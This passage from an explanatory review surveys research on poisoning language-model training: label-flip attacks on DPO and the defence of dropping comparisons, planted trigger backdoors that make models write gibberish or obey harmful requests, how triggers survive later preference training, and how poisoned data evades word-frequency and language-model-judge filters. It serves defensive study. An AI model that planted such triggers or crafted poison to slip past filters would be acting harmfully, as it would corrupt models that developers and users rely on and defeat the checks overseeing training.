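They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference policy. But they compare a minimum for DPO with a maximum for RLHF, and the minimum is positive only if clean data are scarce or the target is far from the reference policy. With λ at 1 and 10,000 clean comparisons, D would have to exceed about 53 for the minimum to be positive. They expect large distances in practice, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any.

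### Flipping labels

An attacker inside a labelling company might be able to flip some people's choices but not add new prompts. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this attack on DPO with the same simple kind of policy. They prove that flipping one choice shifts the training gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The attacker calculates the gradient that the honest data would produce at the target policy, then looks for a set of flips that cancels it. If that gradient has length G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

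There may be no set of flips that reaches the attacker's target, and determining whether one exists is NP-hard in general. The answer depends largely on whether the flips push the gradient in similar directions. Suppose each flip can shift the gradient by at most 1. A hundred flips in the same direction can shift it by up to 100. If the cosine of the angle between any two directions is between -0.01 and 0.01, a hundred flips can shift it by at most √(100 + 0.01 × 100 × 99), or about 14, so no choice of 100 flips could reach a target that requires a shift of 20.

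In a test on 50 real comparisons, Yang and colleagues built the target policy from seven flips, and both their search methods found all seven. An informed attacker can therefore find a small set of flips when one exists, but the test doesn't show how often such a set exists for a policy somebody would want to teach.

A developer can use the same calculation for defence. A flip's effect is the same size whether or not the label has already been flipped, so the developer can rank its comparisons by how much damage a flip would do, without trying to identify which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose dropping the top K comparisons, where K is the largest number of flips the developer thinks possible. A milder version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

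Dropping comparisons loses information even if nobody has attacked. Let S be the combined effect of the K most dangerous flips, δ the effect of the next one, and N the number of comparisons. The paper's explicit limit on the error in the gradient is

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

Without any defence, the error is at most S/N, which is always smaller than the bound with the defence. The bounds therefore don't prove that the defence helps, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be used to rank the methods. Discarding good data may add much less error than the first term allows. In their experiments, dropping comparisons helped most when the flips were concentrated among the dangerous comparisons. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead flip labels just below the cutoff.

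### Triggers

All these attackers need the honest data because their poisoned data has to outweigh it. An attacker can avoid most of this work by planting a trigger, a phrase that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears in the prompt.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest test of this kind up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a trigger meant to make a model write gibberish. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Even so, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the trigger work at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model,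 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The vote between A and B suggests why a trigger requires so little. To change the model's answer to an ordinary prompt, the attacker has to outvote the honest people who voted on it. If the attacker adds an odd phrase to the prompt, no honest person has voted on that version, so there is no majority to overturn, and the attacker doesn't need to know how people voted on the ordinary version or how many did.

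Experiments on broader changes fit this explanation. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that an attacker using DPO's own scores to choose which pairs to poison needed only 0.5% of the preference data to plant a trigger, but that making a model harmful in general, with no trigger, could take as much as 25%. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to make models fond of a chosen person, country or religion. Their success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

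Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they didn't check whether triggers planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Their results therefore don't show that anyone could use 250 documents to sabotage a commercial chatbot. One of their triggers gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the study, that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

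### What later training does to a trigger

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether triggers survive preference training, though they planted the triggers during fine-tuning and used models of at most 8 billion parameters. When they poisoned about 90 examples, 2% of those that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. After preference training on clean data, with either RLHF or DPO, it almost never worked.

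However, the clean training had deactivated the trigger without removing it. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and up to 1% of the preference pairs, the trigger worked nearly every time after DPO. With poisoned preference pairs alone, the attacker had to poison 2% of the data to get the same result. With RLHF, poisoning 5% of the pairs had little effect alone, but it succeeded when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples. A developer who tested each stage separately would underestimate the risk.

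DPO was easier to poison than RLHF here, though Nika and colleagues predict the opposite for distant targets. The results don't strictly conflict, because this attacker flipped randomly chosen pairs and wanted only to plant a trigger, while their attacker designs each comparison and wants to change the whole policy.

Even a model that has learned a false preference may not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. Both models learned to favour the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but not necessarily likely overall. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and makes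 the rejected answer even rarer, the model has the preference but will seldom give either answer.

Ordinary users can also supply false preferences, since some developers train on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested an attack that requires no special access, using 2,000 preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned. After DPO, the planted content appeared in 5% of the model's open-ended answers, and the model's score on a general knowledge test didn't change significantly. The effect is small, but a developer who checked only general test scores would have missed it.

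### How well filters find the poison

Filters vary widely in how much poison they catch. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) looked for poisoned preference pairs using the scores of a reward model for generated images. The best test caught 8.6% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest pairs, which is only slightly better than flagging pairs at random. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones, and even the most promising filter missed most of them. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine types such as images and text, caught 98.4% of the poison on average over 19 attack set-ups, with 5.4% false alarms.

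Draganov and colleagues ran two filters on an older trigger attack and on their own attack. One filter looks for unusual word frequencies, and the other uses a language model to judge the examples. The poisoned examples in their own attack are short, ordinary answers that a model wrote after being told to love the target.

| Filter and attack | Poison caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, older trigger attack | 100% | 0% |
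| Word frequencies, *Phantom Transfer* | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge, older trigger attack | 100% | 6.0% |
| Language-model judge, *Phantom Transfer* | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

(The false-alarm rates for *Phantom Transfer* come from a separate clean dataset.) The judge did little better when the researchers told it the target and explained the attack, catching between 1.4% and 5.8%. These low rates are partly by design, because the researchers had already removed every example that a judge built on the same model flagged as suspicious. In effect, the attacker knew the filter and had checked the data against it before the test.

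The filtering also hardly changed what the models learned. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of answers after a random tenth of the pro-British data was removed, and in 56% after the informed judge filtered the data. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced this only to 44%. But every example in these datasets was poisoned, so the attacker controlled far more of the data than most contributors could.

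A filter's catch rate matters most when the attacker can supply only a limited number of documents. Suppose *TraceGuard*'s catch rate held for pretraining text, which it wasn't designed for. About 4 of 250 poisoned documents would get through, and an attacker would have to submit more than 15,000 to get 250 past it. With a filter that catches 8.6%, the attacker would need to submit only about 274. *TraceGuard* would also discard roughly one in 19 unpoisoned documents.

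### What an outsider can find out

An outsider can learn from a developer's published guidelines which answers the developer wants its model to favour. But the guidelines seldom show how strongly the model should favour one answer over another, and training may not have produced the preferences they describe.

An outsider can learn more from open weights, especially if the developer releases the model from both before and after preference training. Suppose the earlier model gives answer A with probability 10% and answer B with probability 20%, and the later model gives A with probability 40% and B with probability 10%. A is now four times as likely and B half as likely, so the implied reward gap is β × log 8, or about 2.1β. An outsider can calculate this for any pair of answers to the same prompt. They can rank the answers without knowing β, but they need it to recover the gaps on the reward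 model's scale.

Someone who can only ask the deployed model questions can estimate how often it gives each answer, but not how much of that comes from preference training. Direct questions can still reveal a planted preference. Draganov and colleagues had a language model judge each tested model's answers to questions such as what its favourite thing was. The judge flagged a problem in every test of the models whose bias showed without a trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

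Knowing a model's existing preferences may not help an attacker much. The researchers asked three sizes of one model which public figure was more admirable in every pair from a set of 30. They then tried to make the models favour each figure in turn. The attack tended to work better for figures that a model already liked, but the relationship was weak, and in the largest model it was mostly noise.

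Developers can keep their preference data, β, reward model and filters private. Secrecy is an obstacle for policy-teaching and label-flipping attackers, who need the preference data and the reference policy. It hinders them less when a developer trains on a public dataset, such as the Anthropic preference data that Sanderson and colleagues used, because an outsider can download most of what the attack requires. An attacker who plants a trigger needs only a way to get its examples into the training data.
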